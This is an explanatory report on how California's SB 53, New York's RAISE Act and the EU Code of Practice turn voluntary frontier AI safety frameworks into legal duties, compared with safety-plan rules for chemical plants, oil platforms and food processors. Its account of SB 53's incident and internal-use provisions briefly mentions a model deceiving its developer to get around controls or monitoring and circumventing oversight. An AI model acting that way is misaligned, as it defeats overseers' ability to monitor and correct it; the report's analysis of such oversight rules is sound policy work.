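# Turning voluntary AI safety frameworks into legal requirements

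## How voluntary safety frameworks became law

A safety framework is a document in which a developer of advanced artificial intelligence states which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for, what level of capability will lead it to act, and which protections it will then apply. Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily published the first of these documents in 2023. Since January 2026, a California statute, SB 53, has required the largest developers to write, publish and follow one. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, imposes nearly the same duty from 1 January 2027. In the European Union, developers can meet part of their duties under the EU AI Act by signing a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and writing a comparable document for the regulator. Legislators in California and New York call the document a frontier AI framework, and the drafters of the EU Code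 call it a Safety and Security Framework.

### What a framework contains

*International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a review of the evidence that an advisory panel from 30 countries commented on, lists four elements that most frameworks share. Developers run evaluations, which are tests meant to draw out everything a model can do. They define capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stronger protections. They describe how they will keep outsiders from stealing the model's weights, the numerical parameters that anyone with a copy could use to run the model. They also list mitigations, which are measures that lower a risk, from limiting access to halting development. The frameworks mainly address chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act on their own.

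Anthropic groups its protections into AI Safety Levels. In early 2025 it required the third level, ASL-3, for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon of mass destruction. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company applied this threshold to two models. In February 2025 Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released it without ASL-3 protections, and warned of a "substantial probability" that its next model would need them. In May it released Claude Opus 4 with the protections because its tests could not rule out that the model needed them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind took similar precautions over biological weapons that year, and all three companies reported tighter security, controls on deployment and real-time monitoring.

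Anthropic acted because it was unsure whether Claude Opus 4 could help a novice build a weapon. Each developer decides in its framework whether a threshold takes effect on proof or on suspicion, and their choices differ. Google, for instance, defined its cyberattack threshold as the point where a model cuts the cost of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more, and it set an early-warning line below that. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the warning line in 2025, and Google said that a revised model might reach the threshold within months.

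Bengio and colleagues found no clear way to define an acceptable level of risk or to link a given capability to the harm it would probably cause. This weakness in the method matters more once a framework has legal force. Many developers do not state the level of risk they would tolerate, so readers have to infer it from the protections the developers say they will apply.

### From company policies to the Seoul commitments

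Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published a first version of its Preparedness Framework that December. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. A few days later, the British and South Korean governments turned the practice of a few companies into a general pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at the AI Seoul Summit.

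Sixteen companies signed the commitments at the summit, among them Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, the French developer Mistral AI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. The companies agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk, unless reduced, would be intolerable, and to explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds. If no mitigation could do that, they promised not to develop or deploy the model. They also promised to be open with the public about how they carried out the commitments, and to share more detail with trusted parties such as their home governments.

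The pledge had a visible effect. By November 2025 Bengio and colleagues counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced a framework, more than half of them that year: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. IBM, Mistral AI and Samsung Electronics, which had signed in Seoul, were not on the list nine months after the deadline, although a company may have had a document that the researchers did not count. The commitments set no penalty for missing the deadline.

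### Why a voluntary framework binds nobody

A developer that voluntarily publishes a safety framework can ignore or withdraw it. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a company that releases a model without following the steps in its own safety policy. The release may break no law, even if it is plainly risky. Courts can still apply tort, contract or criminal law to a new technology, but they usually do so after somebody has been harmed, and skipping a test causes no immediate harm.

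Many American and European whistleblower laws protect employees who report illegal conduct. An engineer who reveals that her employer has broken a voluntary policy may therefore have no protection against dismissal.

The limited evidence on whether companies keep such promises is not encouraging. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which companies had carried out earlier voluntary commitments unevenly, doing best on marking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights, which safety frameworks are supposed to cover. The same review cites work by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, on 20 organisations that reported on their risk management. Few disclosed their full methods or systematically checked whether their documented controls matched real-world results.

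### The developer writes the rule, the state enforces it

To close the gap, legislators required developers to write their own plans and then held them to those plans, a technique that scholars of regulation call management-based regulation. The other broad option was a prescriptive mandate, in which legislators would have set the tests, thresholds and protections themselves.

SB 53 is the plainest example of the technique. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's public database of AI laws as *California SB 53* (2025), requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework. The duty covers developers of a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, if they and their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The framework must describe the developer's approach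 to a list of topics related to catastrophic risk, including thresholds and mitigations. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack or help with a biological weapon.

The developer decides what to write under each heading. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection prepared for legislators shortly before the final votes, states that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. But the developer must then follow its own framework, and the Attorney General can sue if it does not.

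A developer that promises outside testing before it releases any model above its threshold for biological weapons, and then releases such a model without the testing, now risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million, where before 2026 it would have risked embarrassment. A competitor whose framework never mentioned testing before release could release an identical model without breaching the duty to follow its own framework. It would only have to state how far outside evaluators took part, in the transparency report required for each new frontier model. The first developer can also change its promise by making a material modification to its framework, provided that it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days.

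In its findings, the legislature accepted that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, but it wanted a legal requirement because not all of them were reporting consistently or fully enough to protect the public. The statute also changes the position of the engineer in the earlier example, because a breach of the framework is now a breach of the law. California therefore protects employees who work on these risks when they report such a breach to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager.

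The European Union arrived at similar requirements through a longer process. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, its term for the large-scale dangers of such models. Independent experts then drafted the Code of Practice as one way to show compliance. A developer that signs the Code's safety and security chapter agrees to write a Safety and Security Framework, give it to the European Commission's AI Office and implement it. Developers can decline to sign, but the Act's requirements still apply to them.

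### "Trust but verify"

A group of academics strongly influenced California's choice. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a more demanding safety bill, and asked three scholars to lead a study of how the state should govern AI: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their study, the California Report, appeared in June 2025. It took no position on any particular bill, but the sponsors of SB 53 then tried to write its "trust but verify" reasoning into law.

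The argument starts from the premise that developers understand their own models better than anyone else, and outsiders see little of that knowledge. The report cites the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 developers on what they disclosed. On average they earned 47% of the available marks for information about risks and 31% for mitigations. Evidence on the gravest dangers remains incomplete, so legislators who act early may impose useless rules, while those who wait for proof may act too late. Bommasani and colleagues therefore favour laws that produce evidence. A duty to disclose is a comparatively light burden if the danger turns out to be small, since companies already hold most of the information, and it lets the state find out sooner if the danger turns out to be large.

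Bommasani and colleagues draw on the history of the tobacco and oil industries to argue that trusting companies is not enough. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, while they paid for public statements that stressed doubt. ExxonMobil's researchers projected global warming with an accuracy of 63% to 83%, while the company called such projections speculative. In both industries, the firms had the best evidence and the public learned of it late. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that a government should draw on a company's expertise and also give outsiders the means to check its claims. They recommend independent risk assessments, legal protection for the researchers who conduct them, whistleblower protections, and a system for reporting incidents after a model's release.

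The report expressly does not attribute the motives of tobacco or oil companies to AI developers. Its cases come from industries already notorious for concealment, so they show what can happen when a firm keeps its knowledge to itself, but not how often it does. The report also praises building codes for balancing safety and economic output, but these codes are prescriptive. In California, for example, a step in a household staircase may rise no more than 7.5 inches. Builders arrived at such numbers through long trial and error. AI has no equivalent, since the report describes current methods of evaluating models as "nascent and ad hoc". This is probably the best reason for letting developers write the first version of the rules themselves.

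The report also answers several objections. On trade secrets, it argues that a developer loses little by publishing what its competitors already know, and can give more sensitive material to the government alone. A company might argue that forced disclosure violates its freedom of speech under the First Amendment, but the report cites precedents that favour mandates that concern plain facts and impose no undue burden. The hardest objection is that publication becomes a substitute for change, which critics call "transparency washing". The report predicts that journalists, researchers and officials will use what companies publish to hold them to account, but it also calls transparency insufficient without some means of verification.

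SB 53 adopted only part of the programme. The legislature kept the whistleblower protections and required developers to report critical safety incidents, such as harmful loss of control over a model, to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. Developers must still explain their approach to outside assessment, but the statute does not require them to hire an assessor.

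### The three regimes side by side

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* identifies it as the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI safety, and notes that Newsom offered it as a blueprint for other states in the absence of a comprehensive federal law.

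New York followed California within three months, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 (Silberman and Glosson, *NY RAISE Act Raises The Bar For Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She objected at the time that the bill's obligations were not specific enough and announced that the legislature had agreed to amend it. She signed the amendments, which align the act with California's, on 27 March 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the original article with a text that repeats the Californian duty to write, implement, comply with and publish a framework. It also makes a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services responsible for implementing the act, while the Attorney General sues for breaches of a framework.

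California caps penalties at $1 million per violation, while the EU's maximum fine rises with a company's turnover. California's cap equals 0.2% of the revenue at which a developer first comes under the duty, and a far smaller share of the largest companies' revenue. The EU fines apply to breaches of the AI Act, since the Code carries none of its own, and the Commission gained the power to impose them a year after the duties began.

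| Regime | Adopted | In force | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Signed 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Attorney General, by civil action | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Signed 19 December 2025; amended text signed 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Attorney General, by civil action; an office in the Department of Financial Services administers the act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
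| EU, Code of Practice under the AI Act | AI Act adopted 13 June 2024; Code published 10 July 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models from 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breach of the AI Act |

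## Self-written safety plans required by law in other industries

SB 53 relies on an approach that other industries used before AI safety frameworks existed. Since the 1990s, the law has required American chemical plants and meat processors, and the operators of British offshore oil platforms, to write plans for controlling their own hazards and to follow them. Their experience gives some evidence of what this requirement achieves, although few researchers have compared firms that had to plan with similar firms that did not.

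### When regulators leave the plan to the firm

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, gave the technique its name. They divide a firm's activity into planning, acting and output, and count pollution, injuries and other harms as output along with the goods the firm sells. A technology-based rule applies to the acting stage, for example by requiring a factory to install a particular filter. A performance-based rule applies to the output and limits the harm itself. Management-based regulation applies to planning and requires a firm to identify its hazards, choose its own measures against them, check that the measures work and correct failures.

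American pipeline regulators use three kinds of rule, as the National Academies explain in *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018). Engineers understand how steel pipe corrodes, and one remedy works almost everywhere, so the regulator requires every operator to protect its pipes with a weak electric current. To prevent bursts, it sets a formula for the maximum safe pressure and lets designers choose the steel and wall thickness. Damage from digging is harder to prevent with a uniform rule because the risk depends on who lives and works near the pipe. Operators must join a "call before you dig" system and also write their own damage-prevention programmes.

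Coglianese and Lazer expect management-based regulation to work better than fixed rules when two conditions hold. The government cannot cheaply measure the harm, which rules out a performance standard, and firms differ widely or their technology changes quickly, so no single device or procedure suits them all. Under these conditions, the firm knows far more than the regulator about what could go wrong, and management-based regulation is meant to use that knowledge.

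Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that AI meets these conditions. AI tools differ in purpose, design and training data, and they change too fast for a regulator to specify the right precautions in advance. For instance, a ban on racial variables would not stop a model from learning to discriminate through zip codes, and it could keep developers from detecting the problem. Coglianese and Crum therefore want the law to require firms to keep AI under continuous human oversight, which they compare to a leash. They still accept ordinary performance tests for narrow uses, such as an AI-assisted braking system in a car.

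The frontier AI laws do not cover much of the variety in AI's uses, from cancer screening to film recommendations. A handful of companies train frontier models in broadly similar ways. The argument for letting these companies write their own plans therefore depends mostly on how fast the technology changes and how hard its dangers are to measure.

### Why the law must require both the plan and its use

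Coglianese and Lazer also model the firm's decision, where C is the cost of planning and M is the firm's gain or loss from carrying out the plan. The firm learns M only by planning, so it must decide whether to plan based on the expected value, E(M). Without any law, it plans if E(M) is greater than C, and it carries out the plan if M turns out to be positive.

Some firms have reason both to write a plan and to carry it out, so a voluntary scheme is enough. Others would gain from carrying out a plan but do not expect to, so they never make one. For them, a legal duty to plan is enough. The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act takes this approach. It requires firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but does not require them to follow the plan. In one survey that Coglianese and Lazer cite, about 80% of the facilities had carried out at least some of the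 projects they had identified. Probably the most common case is that firms gain from neither planning nor carrying out the plan, and the government has to enforce both.

A law that enforced only the plans that firms had volunteered could discourage firms from planning. Coglianese and Lazer give the example of a firm that sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal a way to save $1 million. Its expected gain from planning is $100,000, so it will plan if planning costs less than that. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that planning will reveal a measure that helps only the public, and that the regulator will force the firm to spend $2 million on it. The firm now expects to lose $100,000 by planning, so it decides not to plan.

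The same problem would have arisen if California had only made existing AI safety frameworks binding, since a developer could have avoided the law by having no framework. SB 53 and the RAISE Act prevent this by requiring large developers to write a framework and follow it.

The duties work only if firms expect a penalty for ignoring them. The expected penalty is the chance that the regulator detects a breach multiplied by the size of the sanction, so a government can raise it by inspecting more often or by imposing larger fines. The older industries differ greatly in how often regulators inspect them.

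### Chemical plants in the United States

After an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people in 1984, American regulators looked for new ways to prevent such disasters. In 1992 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which protects workers, adopted a standard called process safety management. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) followed in 1996 with its Risk Management Program, which protects people living near a plant. OSHA's standard covered more than 25,000 facilities and the EPA's program more than 15,000. A firm subject to both could use one system to comply with them.

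Under OSHA's standard, the firm writes its own plan. It must identify what could go wrong in each process that involves a dangerous chemical, and rank the processes by factors such as the number of workers at risk and any past accidents. It must then write operating procedures for normal conditions and emergencies, certify them every year, and audit its own compliance every three years.

The EPA's rule also requires a firm's operating procedures to give clear instructions for each process under eight headings, including start-up, emergency shutdown and equipment inspection. The firm must also retrain employees at least every three years. Massachusetts, by comparison, asks firms for a "good faith and reasonable effort" to find ways of using fewer toxic chemicals. A detailed list makes a missing step easy to spot, but it takes away some of the flexibility that justified the approach. Coglianese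 and Lazer do not think any general formula can settle this trade-off.

Neither OSHA nor the EPA approves a plan before the plant operates. Federal and state environmental inspectors can arrive unannounced and check whether the plan meets the EPA's rule and whether the firm follows it. OSHA can fine a plant for a breach, and the EPA can seek civil penalties. The EPA has also experimented with private auditors, including engineers who work for insurers.

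Evidence on whether these rules work is favourable but weak. Damage claims in the chemical industry fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997, but OSHA's standard dates from 1992 and the EPA's from 1996, so the fall cannot be credited to either rule alone. Coglianese and Nash's *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* describes a more informative study by Paul Kleindorfer of the University of Pennsylvania. He analysed nearly 2,000 accidents at more than 15,000 chemical facilities and found that economic conditions, regulation and pressure from the local community all influenced accident and injury rates.

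### Offshore oil platforms in Britain

In July 1988 an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended requiring every operator to demonstrate the safety of its installation in a document called a safety case. Regulations made this compulsory in 1992.

The regulator has a stronger role in Britain's offshore oil and gas industry than in the American chemical industry. The operator writes the safety case, but the Health and Safety Executive must accept it before the installation can operate. Its inspectors then visit the platform. It is a criminal offence for the operator not to follow the procedures in its safety case.

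According to the National Academies, the British regulator keeps detailed requirements for hazards that engineers understand well and uses the safety case to cover what those requirements miss. A rule about drilling equipment or helicopter transport may prevent many injuries but do little to prevent an explosion, because explosions tend to result from several faults interacting on a particular platform. American offshore regulators combine specific rules with compulsory management systems for the same reason.

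It is hard to say how many disasters the safety case has prevented. The Transportation Research Board (TRB), the National Academies division that produced the 2018 study, notes that rules against rare catastrophes are inherently hard to evaluate because such events seldom happen with or without the rule. The National Academies also conclude that researchers have not systematically tested which designs of safety regulation work best, and that claims about their merits too often rest on anecdotes.

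### Food processing, and plans that existed only on paper

The data are better for food, because contamination is common and laboratories can measure it. American meat inspectors traditionally checked carcasses by sight and smell, which could not detect bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture (USDA) required meat and poultry plants to adopt a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) imposed similar requirements on fish and juice processors.

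Under HACCP, a food plant draws a flow chart of its production and identifies the hazards at each stage. It then picks the points where it can control them, such as cooking, and sets a limit for each, such as a minimum temperature. It also writes down how it will monitor the limits and what it will do when a batch falls outside them, and keeps records that inspectors can read.

American regulators do not approve these plans in advance, while Canada requires advance approval of fish processors' plans. Coglianese and Lazer attribute the difference to funding, since the FDA had too few staff to review every plan. USDA inspectors are continuously present in meat plants, but the FDA visited fish processors only once a year. In about half of those visits, the production line chosen for inspection was not running, so the inspector could only review paperwork. A plant breaks the rules if its plan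 is inadequate or if it ships contaminated food. The USDA can also suspend inspection at a meat plant, which stops the plant from lawfully selling its products.

After HACCP began, Salmonella rates in American meat and poultry fell by about 10% to 60%, depending on the product. Illnesses from seven kinds of bacteria that health officials track fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. These are comparisons over time, without a control group of plants outside the system. The USDA also introduced numerical limits for Salmonella and E. coli alongside the plans, so the limits may account for some of the improvement.

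Many of the plans were poor. In 2000 and 2001 the USDA reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth, slightly less than 1% of those it inspected, and found significant violations of the HACCP rules in 44. In 42 of these the analysis of hazards was incomplete, even though the plants had written plans and government inspectors on site. Most fish processors also had plans that violated the FDA's rule three years after it took effect.

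Meat plant inspectors could tell whether a company was following its plan, but they lacked the expertise in microbiology to judge whether the plan was good. Officials in the two largest inspection offices estimated that they might need another five years to review every plan in their areas. A company could therefore comply for years with a plan that overlooked a serious hazard. Coglianese and Lazer do not link any of these plans to a disease outbreak, so the reviews show bad planning but not how much harm it caused.

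Some of the bad planning may have been deliberate. A company gains little by listing a hazard that an inspector would never notice, especially if it is expensive to fix. One critic of HACCP warned that companies would falsify their records unless the law protected employees who spoke up. This suggests that the whistleblower protection in SB 53 matters most for hazards known only inside the company.

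### The studies with a comparison group

The best evidence comes from state laws on toxic chemicals. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, studied 14 American states that required manufacturers to plan how to reduce pollution. She followed just over 31,000 plants over several years and compared changes at plants covered by a planning law with changes at other plants. The regulated plants made larger cuts in the total weight of toxic chemicals they released, and were more likely to take steps to reduce pollution at its source. Coglianese and Nash summarise results she presented at a Harvard conference, in which regulated plants cut their releases by nearly 60,000 pounds more than comparable plants.

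Measuring a planning law's effect requires comparison with places that lack one, because toxic releases were falling in many places anyway. Massachusetts reported that its firms cut these releases by 87% between 1990 and 1999 and gave its planning law part of the credit. But other New England states without such programmes also did better than the national average.

*The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* estimates the effects of state pollution-prevention programmes from differences in when states adopted them. It reports strong evidence that the programmes can influence pollution, and that a 1990 federal law had a significant effect on toxic releases.

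These findings don't show how long the gains last. A firm that carries out only the projects that save it money may run out of them after a few years. Some experts at the Harvard conference instead expected the gains to grow, because what a firm learns by planning may not affect production until it next designs a product. Regulators would need to follow the same plants long enough to see which effect was stronger.

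Other schemes produced smaller effects. Richard Andrews of the University of North Carolina and his collaborators surveyed 3,200 manufacturing facilities, some of which had adopted environmental management systems because their customers demanded it. Managers at these facilities reported more progress on energy use, recycling and spills than managers at facilities without a system, but no difference on other measures. These results were self-reported. Jason Scott Johnston of the University of Pennsylvania studied a voluntary federal programme that more than 300 metal finishing firms joined, and concluded that its effect was limited at best. Many of the improvements came before the programme began in 1998.

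Coglianese and Nash conclude that planning requirements deserve wider use but are too unreliable to be the main method of protecting the environment. Many of the experts at the conference doubted that planning alone could persuade a firm to make a large investment or change its business strategy. The same doubt applies to AI, because the most expensive promise in a safety framework is to delay or withhold a model that rivals may release. Evidence that firms chose cheap ways to use fewer chemicals does little to show whether a developer would keep that promise.

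Managers' motives may also matter. Robert Kagan of the University of California, Berkeley, and his colleagues studied paper mills in four countries and found that mills whose managers were committed to environmental protection performed better than mills that complied reluctantly. If committed firms both write good plans and get good results because of their commitment, forcing a reluctant firm to write a plan will achieve less than the volunteers' record suggests. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their first frameworks voluntarily, so their conduct may be a poor guide to how a developer will behave if it writes one only because the law requires it.

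### How the AI laws compare

The AI laws impose the same central duty as these older regimes but lack most of the arrangements that let regulators check a plan or measure its effect.

| Feature | Older industries | California and New York | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator approves the plan in advance | Present for British oil platforms and Canadian fish processors; absent for American chemical and meat plants | Absent | Absent; the AI Office receives the framework |
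| Routine inspection | Present, from continuous presence in meat plants to yearly visits to fish processors | Absent; the Attorney General can sue | Absent, but the Commission can evaluate a model itself |
| Agreed measure of harm | Present for bacteria in food and toxic releases; weaker for major accidents | Absent | Absent |
| Accident record | Present, including nearly 2,000 chemical accidents in one study | New; developers must report critical safety incidents | New; developers must report serious incidents |

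The California and New York laws have one advantage over the Massachusetts programme, which treats a firm's plan as confidential. They require developers to publish their frameworks, much as companies publish privacy policies, so outsiders can compare what a developer promised with what it did.

American food regulators' reasons for not approving safety plans in advance are weaker for AI. Coglianese and Lazer recommend involving the regulator early when nobody has settled what a good plan looks like, or when firms have reason to hide what they learn. Both conditions hold for frontier AI. Coglianese and Lazer accept later checks when a small staff must oversee many sites, but a regulator of frontier AI would have perhaps a dozen or two frameworks to read, while food inspectors faced thousands of plans. A lack of expertise is the more likely obstacle. A government office that cannot judge an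 evaluation for biological weapons could, like the meat inspectors, confirm that a company followed its plan but not that the plan was adequate.

Evidence from other industries most clearly supports requiring companies to write safety plans where harm is frequent, easy to measure and fairly cheap to reduce. The catastrophes SB 53 is meant to prevent would be rare, so several years without one could mean either that the frameworks were working or that the danger was small to begin with. Researchers who study chemical plants can learn from smaller accidents, which happen often enough to be counted. The incident reports now required of AI developers could eventually provide similar data if companies report near misses consistently and officials let researchers see enough detail to compare them.

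## What California and New York require a framework to contain

California lets developers write their own safety plans, much as American food and chemical regulators do, but SB 53 lists ten topics that each plan must address. The list is in the law's central provision, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which also sets rules for publishing and changing the plan. New York copied most of this text into the RAISE Act, altered a few phrases, and put a regulator in charge of the law, with power to add to it.

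### Which developers must write a framework

A company's duties depend on how much computing power it uses to train a model and how much money it earns. Under the definitions in SB 53, which AGORA reproduces, a foundation model is one trained on a broad data set, designed for general use and adaptable to many tasks. It counts as a frontier model if its training uses more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past that limit, so the law can apply before a finished model exists.

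The $500 million test for a large frontier developer is based on gross revenue in the previous calendar year, including that of its affiliates, which are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share an owner with it.

Suppose a company spends 8 × 10^25 operations on a base model and another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. Neither stage exceeds the threshold alone, but the total of 1.1 × 10^26 makes the company a frontier developer. It earned $300 million last year, and its parent company earned $400 million from other businesses. The combined $700 million makes it a large frontier developer, so it must publish a framework.

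A rival with an identical model and no parent company earned $480 million. It is a frontier developer, but it does not have to write a framework. If its revenue rises to $520 million this year, it will have to write one starting next January. A company that trains its models with no more than 9 × 10^25 operations has none of these duties, however much it earns.

| Duty | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
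|---|---|---|
| Write, publish and follow a framework | No | Yes |
| Publish a transparency report with basic facts about each new frontier model | Yes | Yes |
| Add summaries of catastrophic risk assessments to that report | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use | No | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
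| New York only: register, disclose owners and pay fees | No | Yes |

Many companies adapt models that others trained. The definition of a frontier developer depends on the computing power a company has itself used or intends to use, so a bank that lightly fine-tunes another company's frontier model would probably not be covered. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, a law firm's comparison of the two statutes, still advises companies that retrain or materially modify frontier models to check whether the laws apply to them.

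These limits may become outdated. In its findings, the California legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models might one day pose a significant catastrophic risk, which might require new legislation. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. It must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The legislature would have to enact any changes.

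### The ten topics

A framework must describe how the developer "approaches" each topic, but the legislature set no threshold, test or level of protection for any of them. The framework only has to cover catastrophic risk, so a developer can leave out dangers such as discrimination or small-scale fraud. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people could already find in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

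The first item on the list requires a developer to explain how it incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The legislature named no specific standards or practices, so the developer picks the ones it considers relevant. The reference to industry practice is partly circular, because a few large developers have set most of that practice.

The developer must describe how it defines the capability thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it assesses models against them. It can use several tiers, as Anthropic does with its AI Safety Levels, and it decides where each threshold falls and how sure it must be that a model has crossed it. One company could set its biological weapons threshold where a model helps a novice and another where it helps a trained virologist, and both would have addressed the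 topic.

The developer must then explain how it applies mitigations based on the results of those assessments. But the legislature did not state how much a mitigation must reduce the risk, or require developers to promise to stop training a model they cannot make safe.

Fourth, the framework must describe how the developer reviews its assessments and mitigations when it decides whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. Deploying means making the model available to an outside party, except where the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Sending a model to outside testers therefore does not count. The legislature did not define extensive internal use, so a developer could decide that it begins when a few hundred engineers start using a model, or only when the model starts running experiments without supervision. The developer also chooses who makes the release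 decision and what finding would block a release.

The developer must also describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and how well its mitigations work. It decides whether to hire assessors, how much access to give them and what to do with their findings. A company might well satisfy the wording by promising only to consider outside testing case by case, though readers would learn little from that.

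The framework must also explain how the developer will revisit and update it, including any events that trigger an update, and how the developer decides that it has modified a model enough to require a new public transparency report. This gives the developer some influence over when it must report. Companies often improve a model through a series of small updates, and a developer that judges each update separately might never reach its own threshold, even if the total change since its last report exceeds it.

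The seventh topic is the security of unreleased model weights, which must cover theft or tampering by both insiders and outsiders. It applies even to models that customers can already use through a website, if the company has not released their weights. The developer chooses which attackers to defend against, so it can meet the requirement by preparing for ordinary criminals rather than a foreign intelligence service.

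The framework must also describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. California's statute defines four kinds. Three involve actual harm: injury or death after someone steals or tampers with model weights, injury or death after a loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A theft of weights that injures nobody is therefore not a critical safety incident, although a developer could promise to treat it as one. The definition leaves out many events like the frequent small accidents that regulators of chemical plants learn from.

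The developer must explain which internal governance practices ensure that staff carry out these processes. It can choose the practices, such as assigning oversight to a board committee, a safety officer or an internal audit team, and it does not have to name a responsible person.

The last topic is catastrophic risk from a developer's own use of its models, including the risk that a model will circumvent oversight. The developer must describe how it assesses and manages this risk, but it decides how much freedom to give its models. A developer may use a model for months before selling it, for example to write code or run research, and without this requirement the public would hear nothing about it during that time.

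### Publishing, redacting and changing the framework

The developer must publish the framework "clearly and conspicuously" on its website. It can redact passages when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must then describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. A company could hide the exact test score that triggers stronger protections against biological weapons if publishing the score would help an attacker, but it would normally have to disclose that it had removed a score. The developer makes these judgements itself, and section 22757.12 contains no procedure for an official to check them.

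The developer must review the framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate", so a developer that finds nothing to change in its review has complied.

The statute requires a developer to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a "material modification", but it does not define that term. Raising a capability threshold would presumably count and renaming a committee would not, while replacing one test with another is less clear. The developer first decides whether a change is material. It does not need anyone's consent to make the change, and the statute sets no standard for the justification.

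A developer has 30 days after changing its framework to publish the new version, so readers can be working from an old text. Suppose a developer raises a threshold on 1 March and releases a model on 10 March that would have crossed the old threshold. It could wait until 31 March to publish the new framework and its reasons for the change. But it would have to publish the model's transparency report by 10 March, and that report must summarise the risk assessments carried out under the framework, so a careful reader might notice the change then. This leaves open whether the developer would meanwhile be breaking its duty to "comply with" the framework on its website.

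### Reports at release and summaries for the state

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include the developer's website, a way for people to contact the developer, and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Companies normally advertise these facts anyway.

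A large frontier developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. Readers can compare these summaries with the framework to look for missing steps. The developer can include all of this in a system card, the technical document that companies already publish with a new model. California encourages, but does not require, developers to match or exceed the industry's best practice in these reports.

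A large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates in writing. The public does not see these summaries, because they are exempt from the state's public records law and the office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The duty covers only assessments the developer has made, and the developer describes in its own framework how it makes them. A company that assessed its internal use once a year might therefore have nothing to summarise in some quarters.

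### Where New York's wording differs

The RAISE Act lists the same ten topics as California's law, in the same order. Under New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), the codified text that takes effect on 1 January 2027, a framework "describes in detail how the large frontier developer handles" them. California's version uses "approaches" instead of "handles" and omits "in detail".

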